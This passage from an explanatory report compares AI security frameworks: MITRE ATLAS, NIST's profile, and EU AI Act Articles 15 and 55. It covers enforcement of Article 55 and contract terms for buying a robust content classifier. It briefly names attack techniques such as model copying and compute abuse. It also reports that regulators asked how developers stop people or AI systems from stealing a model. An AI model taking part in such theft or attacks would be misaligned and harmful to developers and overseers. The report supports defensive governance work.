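| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques, such as copying a model through its interface or running up its owner's bill | Voluntary catalogue |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile | Managing risks to privacy and information security, and from outside components | Voluntary; the profile dates from 2024 |
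| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems must resist poisoned data and models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must run adversarial tests and protect the models' cybersecurity | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

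ATLAS is the most useful of these for planning attacks, and the OWASP list is the most useful for checking that no whole category has been missed. NIST's profile doesn't list abuse of computing resources as a risk, and neither article of the AI Act covers it. A company that relied on those documents alone could overlook slow, compute-heavy requests like those in the vLLM test.

Article 15 comes closest to addressing robust accuracy, since it names adversarial examples. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that amendments delayed the high-risk rules. A tool that screens forum posts probably won't count as high-risk anyway, because the Act's list covers uses such as hiring and policing. The company must still consider the transparency rules that took effect in August, which require chatbots to identify themselves and machine-written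 content to carry a mark that software can detect.

Article 55 applies to the developers of the most advanced models, and the European Commission has begun to enforce it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to model developers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for models with systemic risk. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, asked how developers protect their models and buildings, and how they keep people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen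 didn't name the recipients.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls requests like these legally binding, but that may overstate their legal force, since Mätzler notes that these ones were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq, and fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of a company's annual turnover.

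A developer could answer all of those questions well and still run a TEE whose tenants share a cache. Regulators could ask for results from attacks on the complete service, along with the testers' access and budgets. A forum that uses the screening company doesn't have to wait for regulators. Its contract can specify the expected robust accuracy, the attack and query budget used to measure it, and the exact version of the classifier, and can give the forum the right to repeat the test after every major update.
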